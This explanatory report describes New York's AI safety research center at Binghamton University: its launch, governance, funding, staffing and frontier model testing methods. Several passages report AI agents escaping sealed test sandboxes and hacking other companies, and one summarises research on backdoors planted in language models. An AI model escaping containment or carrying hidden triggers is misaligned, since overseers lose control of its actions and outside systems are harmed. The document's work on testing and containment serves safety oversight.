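# New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University

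## What did New York announce on November 10, 2026?

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) is a state-backed research center at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). Governor Kathy Hochul launched it on November 10, 2026. The center studies the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. Its tasks are to test those systems independently, do basic scientific research on them, and train specialists in AI safety. Computer scientists Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing are its interim co-directors. Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, and Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research.

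Hochul gave her reason in SUNY's launch release, *Governor Hochul Declares NY Will Lead the Nation in AI Science* (2026): "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." She added that New York was stepping in while the federal government "fails to act". Companies that build advanced AI do much of the safety testing of their own products, so a state needs its own people, computers and methods to check their findings.

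On the same day, the state opened an online portal where the largest AI developers must register under the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law requires companies to tell the state how they handle their models' most serious risks, so most of what the state receives will be the companies' own accounts. Hochul presented the center as a way to check those accounts against evidence.

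### The terms in the announcement

"Frontier" AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Foundation models learn from a broad body of data and can adapt to a range of tasks. New York's RAISE Act applies to those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. The Act places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers," which are companies that train such models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

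An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might ask a model for help breaking into a computer network and grade how much that help would benefit an attacker. The result depends partly on the model's abilities and partly on its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to prevent harmful use or behavior. A model may be able to write an attack but refuse, so a tester will also want to know how easily someone can persuade it to comply. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists similar questions for the center's researchers: whether people can manipulate an AI system, and whether it can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy.

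*Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (Hell Gate, 2026) reports two more specific examples from Morrisett. One involves agents, AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Developers test agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should keep them away from outside systems. The center's researchers would look for ways to stop agents from escaping, as some did when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other example was to work out how best to evaluate the guardrails that AI companies are deploying. Both are problems of method, so the center may well produce better ways of testing first and assessments of particular models later.

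The computing power will come from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private consortium that runs a shared AI computing center at the University at Buffalo, another SUNY campus. Its members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the SUNY system. Researchers at these and other member institutions use its machines for work ranging from drug discovery to wildfire prediction.

A separate office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), carries out the RAISE Act. DIGIT receives the companies' registrations and reports. The center has no such role, but it will work with DIGIT when the state asks, according to FingerLakes1's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

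### How New York got here

The state built up its computing first, then its law, and then its capacity to test. The main dates are these:

- April 2024: Empire AI began, by the dating of Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper. The state budget for fiscal year 2025 put $275 million into it, as FingerLakes1's *New York launches Empire AI consortium* (2024) reported.
- October 11, 2024: Hochul launched the consortium's first phase, with research due to start that fall. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) credits a contribution from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, with letting researchers start soon.
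- December 19, 2025: Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June.
- January 21, 2026: Hochul announced the center for the first time, as a project of Binghamton University.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signed amendments that gave the RAISE Act its final form.
- September 21, 2026: Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, its deputy director Marc Gilman.
- November 10, 2026: Hochul launched the center in its present form, and the registration portal opened.
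- January 1, 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect.

Hochul signed the Act in December with a memorandum in which she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature on changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes their effect as aligning the Act with California's law on frontier AI. The legislature received the amendments on January 6 and finished work on them on March 11, so they were still pending when Hochul first announced the center in January.

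Preparations since then have run close to the deadline. Spangler (2026) reported Gilman's appointment in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, published in the Long Island newspaper Newsday a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. Gilman, a technology lawyer who was previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, will oversee the rollout of the Act. Large developers have about seven weeks after the portal opens to register before the January 1 deadline.

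### From a campus center to a statewide network

The center that Hochul launched in November differs a good deal from the one she announced in January. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) describes the earlier version.

| | January 21, 2026 | November 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Responsibility and Research | New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research |
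| Form | A research center at Binghamton University | A statewide network with its base at Binghamton; more than 80 scientists, who stay at their own institutions |
| Leaders | None yet; a national search to begin at once | Morrisett and Wing, as interim co-directors |
| Main work | Foundational research into the safety, security and transparency of AI | Independent testing of frontier AI systems, foundational research, and training |
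| Link to the RAISE Act | None stated | Work with DIGIT at the state's request |

Testing was already a minor part of the idea in January. Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, spoke of research that could "test systems, measure performance, and explain how advanced models behave". Secunda led the group of donors behind the center's $30 million founding gift and chairs Empire AI's board. In the release, the center's stated goal was foundational research, and the word "frontier" did not appear. Hochul emphasized public confidence in AI, "particularly in public sector applications", which suggests a focus on the software that government agencies use.

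By November the focus had shifted to the most powerful commercial systems. According to the headline of the launch release, the researchers will test both "Advanced AI Systems and Safety Frameworks". A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and the RAISE Act will require every large frontier developer to publish one. FingerLakes1 reports that the center plans to recruit in areas including biosecurity and the behavior of complex systems that can act on their own. News coverage shifted as well. Pipe Dream had written in the winter about a research center and a large donation, while the technology site Engadget headlined its November story *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026).

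Events during the year probably explain part of the change. Spangler recounted that by September, agents at several developers had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The AI developer Anthropic had said that it found and blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Executives of several large AI companies had called for an industrywide slowdown. Hochul said that month that the state could also investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system. Morrisett's example of agents escaping their sandboxes comes from these incidents. The RAISE Act is probably another reason, because the state is about to receive technical safety documents from the largest AI companies and needs people who can judge them.

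The wider remit is also harder to fulfill. A university center can do foundational research with its own staff and computers, using its own models or ones that anyone can download. To test a company's most advanced system, it needs some form of access to that system, and if the company has not yet released it, the center needs the company's cooperation.

The change in the leadership plan is harder to interpret. In January, SUNY and Binghamton were to begin an "immediate national search" for leaders and affiliated faculty. Ten months later, the center has two eminent leaders, both from other universities and in temporary posts. Their appointments give it a standing in computer science that a new campus institute would have taken years to acquire, but who will run it at full scale is still open.

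### What exists and what the state has promised

According to the release, Hochul "launched" the center on November 10. But Spangler (2026) wrote the same day, in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, that the state "will open" a testing facility, and a day later Hell Gate described the center as "set to launch by the new year". The most natural reading is that Hochul founded the organization and named its leaders in November, and that its work will start around the turn of the year, at about the time the RAISE Act takes effect. As of December 6, 2026, the center has no known test results of its own.

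The center has interim co-directors and founding money, and the registration portal is open. DIGIT has a deputy director. Empire AI is also running. Its second machine, Beta, started up in Buffalo around mid-August, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026).

The center has yet to assemble its scientists. The release says that Morrisett and Wing "will bring together" more than 80 of them, and the state also plans a national recruiting effort. Reports differ on what joining will involve. Hell Gate wrote that the center will "employ" about 80 scientists, but FingerLakes1 reported that they will remain at their home institutions, which suggests affiliates who divide their time more than a staff of 80 in one building. The center also has yet to run its tests, develop tools and standards for other researchers and policymakers, or train new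 specialists.

News since the launch has mostly been about developments around the center. On November 19 Hochul led the groundbreaking for Empire AI's permanent home, a 46,000-square-foot building on the University at Buffalo's North Campus. The building will house the consortium's third phase, Gamma, and should be operating in late summer 2028, so the center will have to do its early work on the existing machines. On November 24 the Columbia student newspaper reported Wing's appointment in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (Keswani, 2026). In the article, Wing stressed the need to protect both individuals and society, so that AI "will do no harm".

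Hochul has signaled that more rules are coming. In late November she signed a five-year moratorium on the sale of toys with AI chatbots. When she signed it, she said she would make AI regulation a key topic of her next State of the State address, the annual speech in which New York's governor sets out an agenda for the legislature (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State address*).

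## Who controls the center and who pays for it?

Governor Hochul's office announced the center and its leaders, Binghamton University houses it, and donors led by Tom Secunda have promised the largest known sum. The center has no known charter, governing board or written policy on publishing its results, though it may have some of these and not have made them public.

### The governor, SUNY and Binghamton

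Binghamton is a SUNY campus, so formal authority over a center there would ordinarily pass from SUNY's board of trustees to the campus president, Anne D'Alleva. The governor appoints most of the trustees with the state Senate's consent. It is unclear whether the board passed a resolution setting up the center. Such a resolution would show which powers the board kept and which it gave to the campus.

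The center's home page, *AI Responsibility and Research*, presents Binghamton University as the host of a research hub for the entire SUNY system. In June 2026 the page listed the center's research aims and its plans to recruit faculty, but no board, conflict-of-interest rules or publication policy.

The appointment of the two interim co-directors, Morrisett and Wing, is just as poorly documented. SUNY and Binghamton were to run the search for leaders, but the launch release that SUNY carried did not include who had chosen the two, how long they would serve, or who would choose their successors. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) adds only that they will lead the center "initially".

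The release describes one line of authority, in which Morrisett and Wing will bring the scientists together "at the Governor's direction". The phrase may be just a press office's courtesy to the governor, but taken literally, it puts Hochul above the co-directors, at least in recruitment. D'Alleva's position is weaker than a campus president's would normally be, because neither co-director works for Binghamton. A written agreement between the universities could settle whom the co-directors report to, but none is public.

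### Empire AI's board

Empire AI has a much clearer legal basis than the center. The state law on it (New York State Senate, *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program*, 2024) makes the Buffalo computing facility state property and has a not-for-profit corporation run it. According to SUNY, the consortium had incorporated and adopted bylaws and "key policies" by October 2024. The governor and legislature also set the size and makeup of its board, which has 14 voting and two advisory members, according to Empire AI.

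Several people with a role in the center sit on that board or have ties to it. As of January 2026, Empire AI's *Governance* listed Secunda as chair and Wing in Columbia's seat. Nine of the 14 voting members represent universities or medical schools. SUNY and the University at Buffalo each have a seat, but Binghamton has none of its own. An earlier board list identified another member, Elizabeth Fine, as Hochul's former counsel (Empire AI, 2025). NYSTAR, the state's science and technology division, sends an observer.

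No known document gives this board authority over the center, and official descriptions of the center's relationship to Empire AI differ. Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) calls the center "part of the Empire AI project". The November release describes it only as "supported by" Empire AI's computers. The board might claim a say in what the center does if the center is part of the consortium's project. If the center only uses the computers, the board's influence would come from deciding how much computer time the center gets. That could still matter a good deal, since a testing program with too little computer time has to drop some tests.

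Wing will be on both sides of that decision, as a director of the center that needs the time and a board member of the consortium that grants it. Boards commonly have a member in that position step aside from the vote. Empire AI's policies may well require this, but their contents are not public.

### Choosing the tests and releasing the results

Neither the state nor the universities has announced who decides which AI systems the center will test. Morrisett gave reporters examples of the center's research, which suggests that the co-directors will set the first agenda. The state can also ask the center to work with DIGIT, the state's RAISE Act office. It is unclear whether the center may refuse such a request, or publish what it learns from that work.

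The power to withhold a result is harder to assign, because there are sometimes good reasons to use it. Suppose the center's researchers find that a model gives usable help with making a biological weapon. They would be right to keep the exact prompts secret, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. But others may want to keep the finding itself secret. The developer might have made confidentiality a condition of access to the model, or state lawyers might want to save the evidence for an enforcement case.

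A publication policy would deal with this in advance. It could let the center delay publishing dangerous technical details for a fixed period, forbid anyone to suppress the conclusion, and name the person who decides when the scientists and a company disagree. Without a policy, the scientists would negotiate each case with the people who supply their money, computers or access to the models.

### The money

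The center's best-documented funding is the $30 million gift. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* describes it as operating money for the center's leadership, faculty researchers and research activities. In January, SUNY attributed the gift to a group of donors led by Secunda but did not name the others. Binghamton University credited only Secunda and called the sum a "commitment". The Giving Pledge, a campaign in which very wealthy people promise to give away most of their fortunes, also presents it as a pledge in *Tom Secunda pledges $30M to advance responsible AI research*. Donors often pay large pledges in installments, so the center may not have received the whole sum yet. The payment schedule is not public.

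The second sum is $25 million in capital, meaning money for a building and equipment. SUNY called it a research capital investment of its own, while Binghamton credited the governor and the legislature. Both could be right, because the state funds much of SUNY's capital spending. In March 2026, two months after Hochul announced the investment, Binghamton still described it as "proposed". The university was also still seeking state funding for a permanent building and planned to house the center temporarily at 4736 Vestal Parkway. It is unclear whether the state budget that lawmakers later enacted includes the $25 million.

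By November the center had a third source of funding. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* describes the $25 million as an "initial" SUNY investment and also lists "state operating and capital support", without giving an amount. The center's full budget is therefore unknown. If the state's operating support is large and recurs every year, it could eventually matter more than the gift.

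Empire AI's $500 million pays for the shared computers, not the center's salaries. According to SUNY, the consortium's 2024 funding plan included $25 million from SUNY over ten years. That promise came 15 months before Hochul announced the center and appears to be unrelated to the center's own $25 million in capital.

The table shows the known sums spread evenly over five and ten years to give a sense of scale. This is only an illustration, because the center has published no spending plan.

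| | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Gift and capital together ($55 million) | $11 million a year | $5.5 million a year |
| Gift alone ($30 million) | $6 million a year | $3 million a year |

The top row overstates what the center could spend on research, because a large part of the $55 million is for a building and equipment. The bottom row is closer to an operating budget. Even at $6 million a year, an equal split among 80 scientists would give each $75,000, less than the full cost of employing a senior computer scientist. It would also leave nothing for engineers, administrators or events. The gift could pay for a small core staff and part of the time of many affiliates, but a full-time institute of 80 researchers would need much more money from the state or new donors.

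SUNY's January release calls the gift "seed funding", which implies that other money will follow. Once the center has spent the gift, it will need another one or a regular line in the state budget. A budget line would be steadier than philanthropy in some ways, but the governor and legislature would decide every year whether to renew it.

### What "independent" means here

State officials have called the center independent since January without defining the word. Spangler's report on the launch put "independent" in quotation marks, as the governor's office's description of the testing. SUNY's January release also calls Secunda the "independent Chair" of Empire AI's board, presumably because Secunda does not represent a member university. A person can be independent in that sense and still be the center's leading donor. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the center is independent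 of AI companies, the governor and its donors.

Hochul promised at the launch that the center would be independent of AI companies, and on present evidence this is the kind of independence it comes closest to having. No AI company owns the center or appears among its named funders. But Secunda's group includes unnamed donors, and SUNY could fill that gap in the evidence by publishing their names.

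The center expects to work with industry. Binghamton's FAQ mentions industry partners, and *Fall Summit* announced an invitation-only meeting for November 12–14 that would bring researchers together with "government and industry partners". The center, Secunda and the state were to pay for the meeting. Some contact with companies is unavoidable because they control the models the center wants to test. It becomes a problem if a tester also consults for a developer, owns its stock or hopes for a research grant from it.

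The usual safeguards are to make testers disclose such interests and to bar them from testing companies in which they have a stake. The center has published no such rule. The scientists' universities may have rules on outside income, but it is unclear how those would work in a network whose members have different employers.

Two members of Empire AI's board have backgrounds in the technology industry. Kim Hazelwood held leadership roles at Meta and Intel, and Howard Morgan chairs B Capital, a venture capital firm. Neither is known to have any part in choosing the center's tests.

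The center is much closer to Governor Hochul than to any company. She announced it twice, is directing the recruitment of its scientists, and leads a state government that will pay some of its costs and can ask it for work. This may cause no friction most of the time, since she wants tough testing of AI companies. The difficult case would be a result that embarrasses the state, such as a serious flaw in a system a state agency uses, or evidence that DIGIT had overlooked a weak safety framework.

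The center's best protection is probably academic freedom, the principle that scholars may choose their own research questions and publish their findings without interference from their employers or funders. The center's structure strengthens this protection because the scientists are to stay at their home institutions. Those at private universities such as Columbia do not work for the state, so a governor who disliked a finding could not dismiss them.

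But academic freedom protects individual scholars and their own work. It does not require the center to run a particular test, release data a company supplied in confidence, or renew the funding of a researcher who has caused trouble. Those decisions belong to whoever runs the center, and the state has not yet explained how far the co-directors can act without its approval.

As a condition of the state's capital commitment, SUNY got Binghamton to agree to rebrand itself so that its name and logo match SUNY's more closely. The rebrand doesn't affect research, and SUNY is working on similar changes with its other university centers. The terms of the state's other support for the center are not public.

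**The donors.** Secunda leads the group that gave the only operating money whose amount is known, and he chairs the board that controls the center's main computers. The gift is the largest academic gift in Binghamton's history, so the university has a strong reason to stay on good terms with him. Nothing suggests that Secunda has tried to influence the research, and he has publicly called for rigorous, independent testing.

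The gift agreement is the most important document here because it would show whether the donors have any say over appointments, topics or publication, but it is not public. An earlier gift from Secunda to Binghamton depended on the passage of Empire AI in the 2025 state budget, according to Binghamton University. That political condition is very different from a say over scientific results, but it is a reason to want to know the terms of the new gift.

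A state law provision, *Empire AI consortium reports* (New York State Senate, 2024), requires the state's Urban Development Corporation to publish a yearly report on the Buffalo computing institute, beginning on May 1, 2027. The report must list the institute's private and academic partners, its areas of research and the amount the state has invested. The provision does not mention the center, so the center's accounts, gift terms and publication rules could remain private unless SUNY or Binghamton chooses to release them.

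## Who will do the research, and whom will the center train?

The state plans to staff the center mainly with scientists who already have jobs elsewhere. Its more than 80 researchers will stay at their colleges and research institutions across New York, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026), which relays an announcement from Columbia University. The state has not published a list of the researchers, so it is unclear how many have agreed to take part.

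### Affiliates or employees?

Hell Gate's report that the center will "employ" these scientists was most likely shorthand. Columbia, which employs Wing, has reason to be careful on this point, and its account matches the one in *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. A Columbia professor who joins would stay on Columbia's payroll and keep the same laboratory, students and teaching duties.

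The center will probably have some employees too. Binghamton University intends the Secunda gift to pay for faculty researchers as well as leaders, and one of the center's stated aims is to recruit people "to Binghamton", from professors to graduate students. The center will likely have a small group in Binghamton and a much larger group of affiliates around the state. Columbia describes the 80 as being at New York institutions, so anyone the center hires from another state would presumably be in addition to them.

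For testing, the hours these people can give matter more than their number. Many American universities let professors spend about one day a week on outside work. If 80 affiliates each gave the center one day a week, it would have the equivalent of 16 full-time researchers, or eight at half a day each. The center has not announced a time commitment, so these figures only give a sense of scale. Capacity could be higher, because professors often involve their laboratories, where doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows do much of the hands-on work. The center could also pay universities to release professors from some of their teaching.

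A center staffed by part-time affiliates would be better placed to invent tests for AI models than to run them on every important release. Developers set the release schedule, and a tester may get only days or weeks with a model before it goes on sale. A professor in the middle of a semester can't easily set other work aside on such short notice. Academics also advance their careers through new findings, while a testing program has to rerun many of the same tests on each new model and maintain the software for them. Full-time research engineers usually do this work, and the center has not announced plans to hire a team of them.

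A network can offer a wide range of specialists. A biosecurity test may need a virologist for a week, and few testing organizations would have enough work for one all year. Empire AI's members include the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and the Flatiron Institute, a center for computational science. If the affiliates come mostly from these members, the co-directors could call on specialists that no single campus has.

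### The fields the state wants to recruit from

The state plans a national recruiting effort in six broad areas:

- The mathematical foundations and limits of AI. Researchers here study what models can learn in principle, and which guarantees about their behavior are impossible to give.
- Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule for every possible input. An ordinary test covers only the inputs that someone tried.
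- Complex systems that can act on their own, such as agents that carry out long tasks or work in groups.
- Hardware security and privacy. This includes protecting the machines that run a model from tampering, and the data on them from theft.
- Interpretability and alignment. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations to explain its answers, and alignment researchers try to make its behavior match the intended goals.
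- AI for scientific research and biosecurity. The same knowledge of biology that makes a model useful in medicine could help someone make a weapon, so these two subjects belong together.

Formal verification is the least familiar of these in public debate about AI, but it is close to both co-directors' expertise. In a typical result, a researcher takes a program *f* that labels images and proves that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a small amount ε. An attacker then cannot change the label by altering *x* within that limit. Such proofs are hard to extend to frontier models, partly because the models are so large and partly because nobody can write a rule such as "never help with an attack" as a precise mathematical condition.

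Wing discussed a related difficulty in a 2021 essay, *Trustworthy AI*. Verification traditionally means checking whether a program *M* has a property *P*, written *M* ⊨ *P*. Wing proposed adding the data, *D*, to get *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, because whether a trained model behaves well depends on the kind of inputs it receives. Researchers would then have to specify which data the guarantee covers, and real users' inputs may fall outside it.

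A more practical target may be the ordinary software around a model. In 2012 Morrisett and colleagues built RockSalt, a checker for a sandbox that Google designed to run untrusted programs in a web browser. They proved that any program the checker accepted would obey the sandbox's rules. A sandbox for AI agents is far more complicated because agents need network connections and many tools, but the work on RockSalt is directly relevant to Morrisett's plan to study how to keep agents from escaping.

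The recruiting list has no separate entry for finding and exploiting flaws in software and networks, a skill testers need to judge how much a model would help an attacker. Some of the people recruited for hardware security may have this skill.

### What Binghamton brings

Binghamton's president, Anne D'Alleva, credits the university's existing AI work to the faculty of its Watson College of Engineering and Applied Science. The university's FAQ about the center gives five examples of AI research on campus:

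| Researcher | Field of work | Closest use for the center |
|---|---|---|
| Zhaohan Xi | Making large AI models more secure and reliable, in health care among other areas | Testing models and their safeguards |
| Yu Chen | Detecting AI-generated content by its digital "footprints" | Tracing deception and misuse |
| Jeremy Blackburn | Cyberbullying, hate speech and "bad actors" online | Studying how people misuse AI |
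| Thi Tran | Reducing clickbait and misinformation on social media | Studying manipulation |
| Shiqi Zhang | AI and robotics, including service robots for visually impaired people | Studying systems that act on their own |

Xi's work is the closest to frontier model testing. In 2023 Xi and colleagues published a defense against backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the text. Their method hides different words in an input and measures how much the model's internal representation of it changes. The representation tends to change more when the input contains a trigger, so the method can detect those inputs. Xi's experience in looking for planted behavior would be useful to any testing program.

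The other four work mainly on online harms and robotics, which matter to the public but aren't closely related to testing whether a model can hack a network or help make a weapon. The university offered the five as examples of its AI research and did not name them as members of the center, so the list is weak evidence about who will join. Their specialties may explain why the center looked beyond the campus once its work included frontier testing.

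The same FAQ lists four "pillars" for the center: safety and security, transparency and interpretability, repeatable science, and values alignment. Repeatable science means creating standards and shared datasets so that researchers who use AI can reproduce one another's results. These pillars fit the campus center that Hochul announced in January. The November recruiting list also includes interpretability and alignment, and adds formal verification, hardware security and biosecurity.

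Blackburn was also due to direct a separate Institute for AI and Society at Binghamton. That institute could help study how people use and abuse AI, but the university has not explained how it will relate to the center.

The national search that SUNY announced in January has produced few visible results so far. Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* lists four announcements, none with a headline about a permanent director or a faculty appointment. The state's November promise of national recruiting suggests that most of the hiring is still to come. American universities usually advertise faculty jobs in the fall and interview in the winter and spring, and the new professors start the following fall. On that schedule, professors hired in the current round would arrive around September 2027, about eight months after the RAISE Act takes effect.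 The center could hire engineers and postdoctoral fellows faster.

On November 23, Targeted News Service carried the university's account of the center's first summit, under a headline about experts gathering to "sharpen focus." The research agenda was evidently still taking shape, which makes it harder to know whom to hire first.

### Whom the center will train

Secunda said in January that the center would help create the "talent pipeline the country needs". The university has since promised opportunities for postdoctoral fellows and graduate students, and a chance for undergraduates to take part in research. The November summit's agenda also included training. The center has not announced any degrees or fellowships, how many places it will offer, or when its first class will begin.

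AI testers need an unusual mix of skills. Programming comes first, because most tests are software that gives a model thousands of questions or tasks and grades the results. Testers also need enough statistics to know what they can conclude from a result. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 100 independent tries, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 3%, which is a lot for a product with millions of users. They need to know the subject being tested, such as biology or network security, to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. They also have to think like someone trying to get around the safeguards, and be discreet about what they find.

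Students can learn some of this in existing courses, but they learn much of it by working on real evaluations beside experienced testers. The center will therefore find it hard to train many people before it has its own testing program. A doctorate usually takes five years or more, so students who start in fall 2027 would finish in about 2032. Fellowships of six months or a year, for people who already know machine learning or computer security, would supply testers much sooner.

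Binghamton and its partners have other AI education programs that are easy to confuse with the center's plans. Binghamton University's *Binghamton and AI* (2026) describes a three-year, $900,000 initiative with four SUNY campuses and two community colleges. It includes a free online course, AI Prep for Careers, which covers basic AI principles, workplace uses and ethics. Binghamton University's *AI for the Public Good* also describes a ten-week research program in the summer of 2026 for 14 undergraduates, two from each of the seven campuses. The course teaches general knowledge about AI to a wide audience. The summer program is closer to what the center needs because it gives students mentored research experience, and some of them might later apply to the center, but neither program trains people to test frontier models.

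Columbia University announced that Google had given the Empire AI consortium a gift for AI education. At Columbia, the statistician Tian Zheng will lead a group of faculty who redesign courses and research training in their own disciplines to take account of AI. The money does not go to the center, but Google develops frontier models that the center may want to test, and it is now a donor to the consortium that supplies the center's computers.

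### The competition for researchers

AI companies hire most of the people the center would like to train or recruit. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 reported that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, while 20% went into academia. In 2011, about 41% went into each. The companies offer higher pay and have the newest models and far more computing power than a university.

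Specialists in AI safety are scarcer still. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. The field has probably grown since, and such counts tend to miss professors who spend only part of their time on the subject. Even so, 80 full-time specialists would have been about 13% of that total. New York can't expect to find 80 people who already call themselves AI safety researchers, so it will have to draw on neighboring fields such as computer security and formal verification, as the recruiting list implies.

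Letting scientists stay where they are is a sensible answer to this shortage. A professor in New York City can join without giving up tenure or moving 180 miles to Binghamton, and the center does not have to match a company's salary. Empire AI's computers also attract academics, who otherwise have to compete for machine time. The arrangement works less well for full-time engineers, who have no university post to keep and would compare the center's pay with a company's.

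The center is also likely to lose many of the people it trains to AI companies. The public would still gain something if they worked on safety there, but the state would have to keep replacing its testers. A student who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to publish findings critical of its model. Any conflict-of-interest rules the center adopts would need to cover job applications and offers as well as stock and consulting work.

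## How is a frontier AI system tested?

The center has described what it wants to test but appears not to have published a protocol, the written plan that fixes a test's tasks, settings and scoring in advance. The center will evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models and develop tools, measurements and standards for researchers and policymakers, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. The governor's office also promised research into how the systems work and whether they behave as intended, Spangler reported.

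More specifically, co-director Morrisett gave the examples of containing agents and judging companies' safeguards. Fellow co-director Wing told Politico that the field needs new techniques for "swarms of autonomous agents", in remarks reposted by Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Testers would have to detect when such a swarm is about to do harm, and then stop it.

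The center will probably start from the methods that other organizations have published. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, published draft guidance on automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published a short guide that builds on NIST's draft. The guide leaves out safeguard testing and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Those are the two subjects Morrisett named, so the center has room to contribute.

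### From a risk to a task

To measure whether a model is dangerous, a tester has to specify who might misuse it and what harm they might cause. Suppose the center wanted to know whether a model makes attacks on hospital computer networks more likely. It would have to decide which attackers to consider, because a model that adds nothing to a professional's skills may add a lot to a beginner's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls for evaluators to be much more explicit about this choice, so that others can check their assumptions and compare results. The center would also have to name the harm, because stealing patient records takes different skills from shutting down equipment.

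Testers next define the exact ability that the test will measure. In the hospital case, this might be getting from one employee's account to the patient database without human help. The testers could then build a copy of a hospital network, put a marked file in the database, and count a success whenever the model retrieves the file.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs tests of this kind on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. Experts build each network with its weaknesses arranged in a chain, so the model has to complete one step of the attack to reach the next. The test starts after the attacker has gained a foothold. When AISI compared open-weight and closed models on its ranges, the networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success on such a range is good evidence that a model can link many steps of an attack together, but weaker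 evidence that it could get through a well-defended hospital network.

Many testers will use existing sets of tasks, known as benchmarks, instead of building their own. An old benchmark may be so easy that current models all score near the top, which makes it useless for comparing them. Its answers may also have leaked into the models' training data. Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk of leaks. NIST has started a program that tests models on data they have never seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

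The International Network also recommends preregistration, a practice common in medical research. The testers write down and approve their plan before they get the model, so they can't quietly change the definition of success after seeing the results. Publishing the plan in advance would also give a state-backed center, whose findings may anger companies or officials, an easy way to defend itself against accusations of bias.

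### Compared with whom?

How alarming a score of 10% is depends on how people do on the same tasks. A model that scores 10% on the hospital test is a serious matter if skilled human attackers score 8%, but it may have added little if untrained volunteers with a search engine score 12%.

The right comparison depends on the risk. Comparing the model with experts shows whether it could do work that now requires a scarce specialist. Comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't shows its "uplift", or how much it adds to what people could already do. The difference matters for policy because a model could fall well short of an expert and still help thousands of novices.

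Human baselines are easy to get wrong. According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), a sound baseline needs a description of the participants and their expertise, the same tools and time limits for people and models, repeated measurements, and a record of anyone the testers excluded. A model given a code library and a full day will look superhuman compared with a person given two hours and no library.

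Comparing models with humans helps testers generalize to new tasks, but many such benchmarks lose their value once models get very good, according to notes on metrics of ability by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If every model beats every human on a test, testers need a harder test or a comparison among models.

### Getting the model's best work

A model's score also depends on how the testers set it up. They may phrase the instructions badly, leave out a tool the model needs, or stop it too early. Evaluators call the work of finding a model's real ability "elicitation." It is essential in tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker with months to experiment will try more than the default settings.

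The amount of computing a model may use is one of the most important test settings. Most models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and agents may take hundreds of actions, so a cap on computing cuts some attempts short. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a study in which models solved harder tasks when researchers raised the caps. Success rates across seven benchmarks rose by as much as 25 percent, The Decoder reported, with especially large gains in cybersecurity and software development. Newer models gained the most, so a tester who keeps last year's cap could underestimate this year's models more than older ones, which would make progress look slower than it was.

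METR's sensible rule is that a single score is enough if a model's score barely changes as spending rises, provided the tester spent a reasonable amount. If the score keeps rising, the tester has to take spending into account when reporting the result. In the hospital test, the center could report success rates at $10, $100 and $1,000 per attempt, and readers could judge which budget a likely attacker would have.

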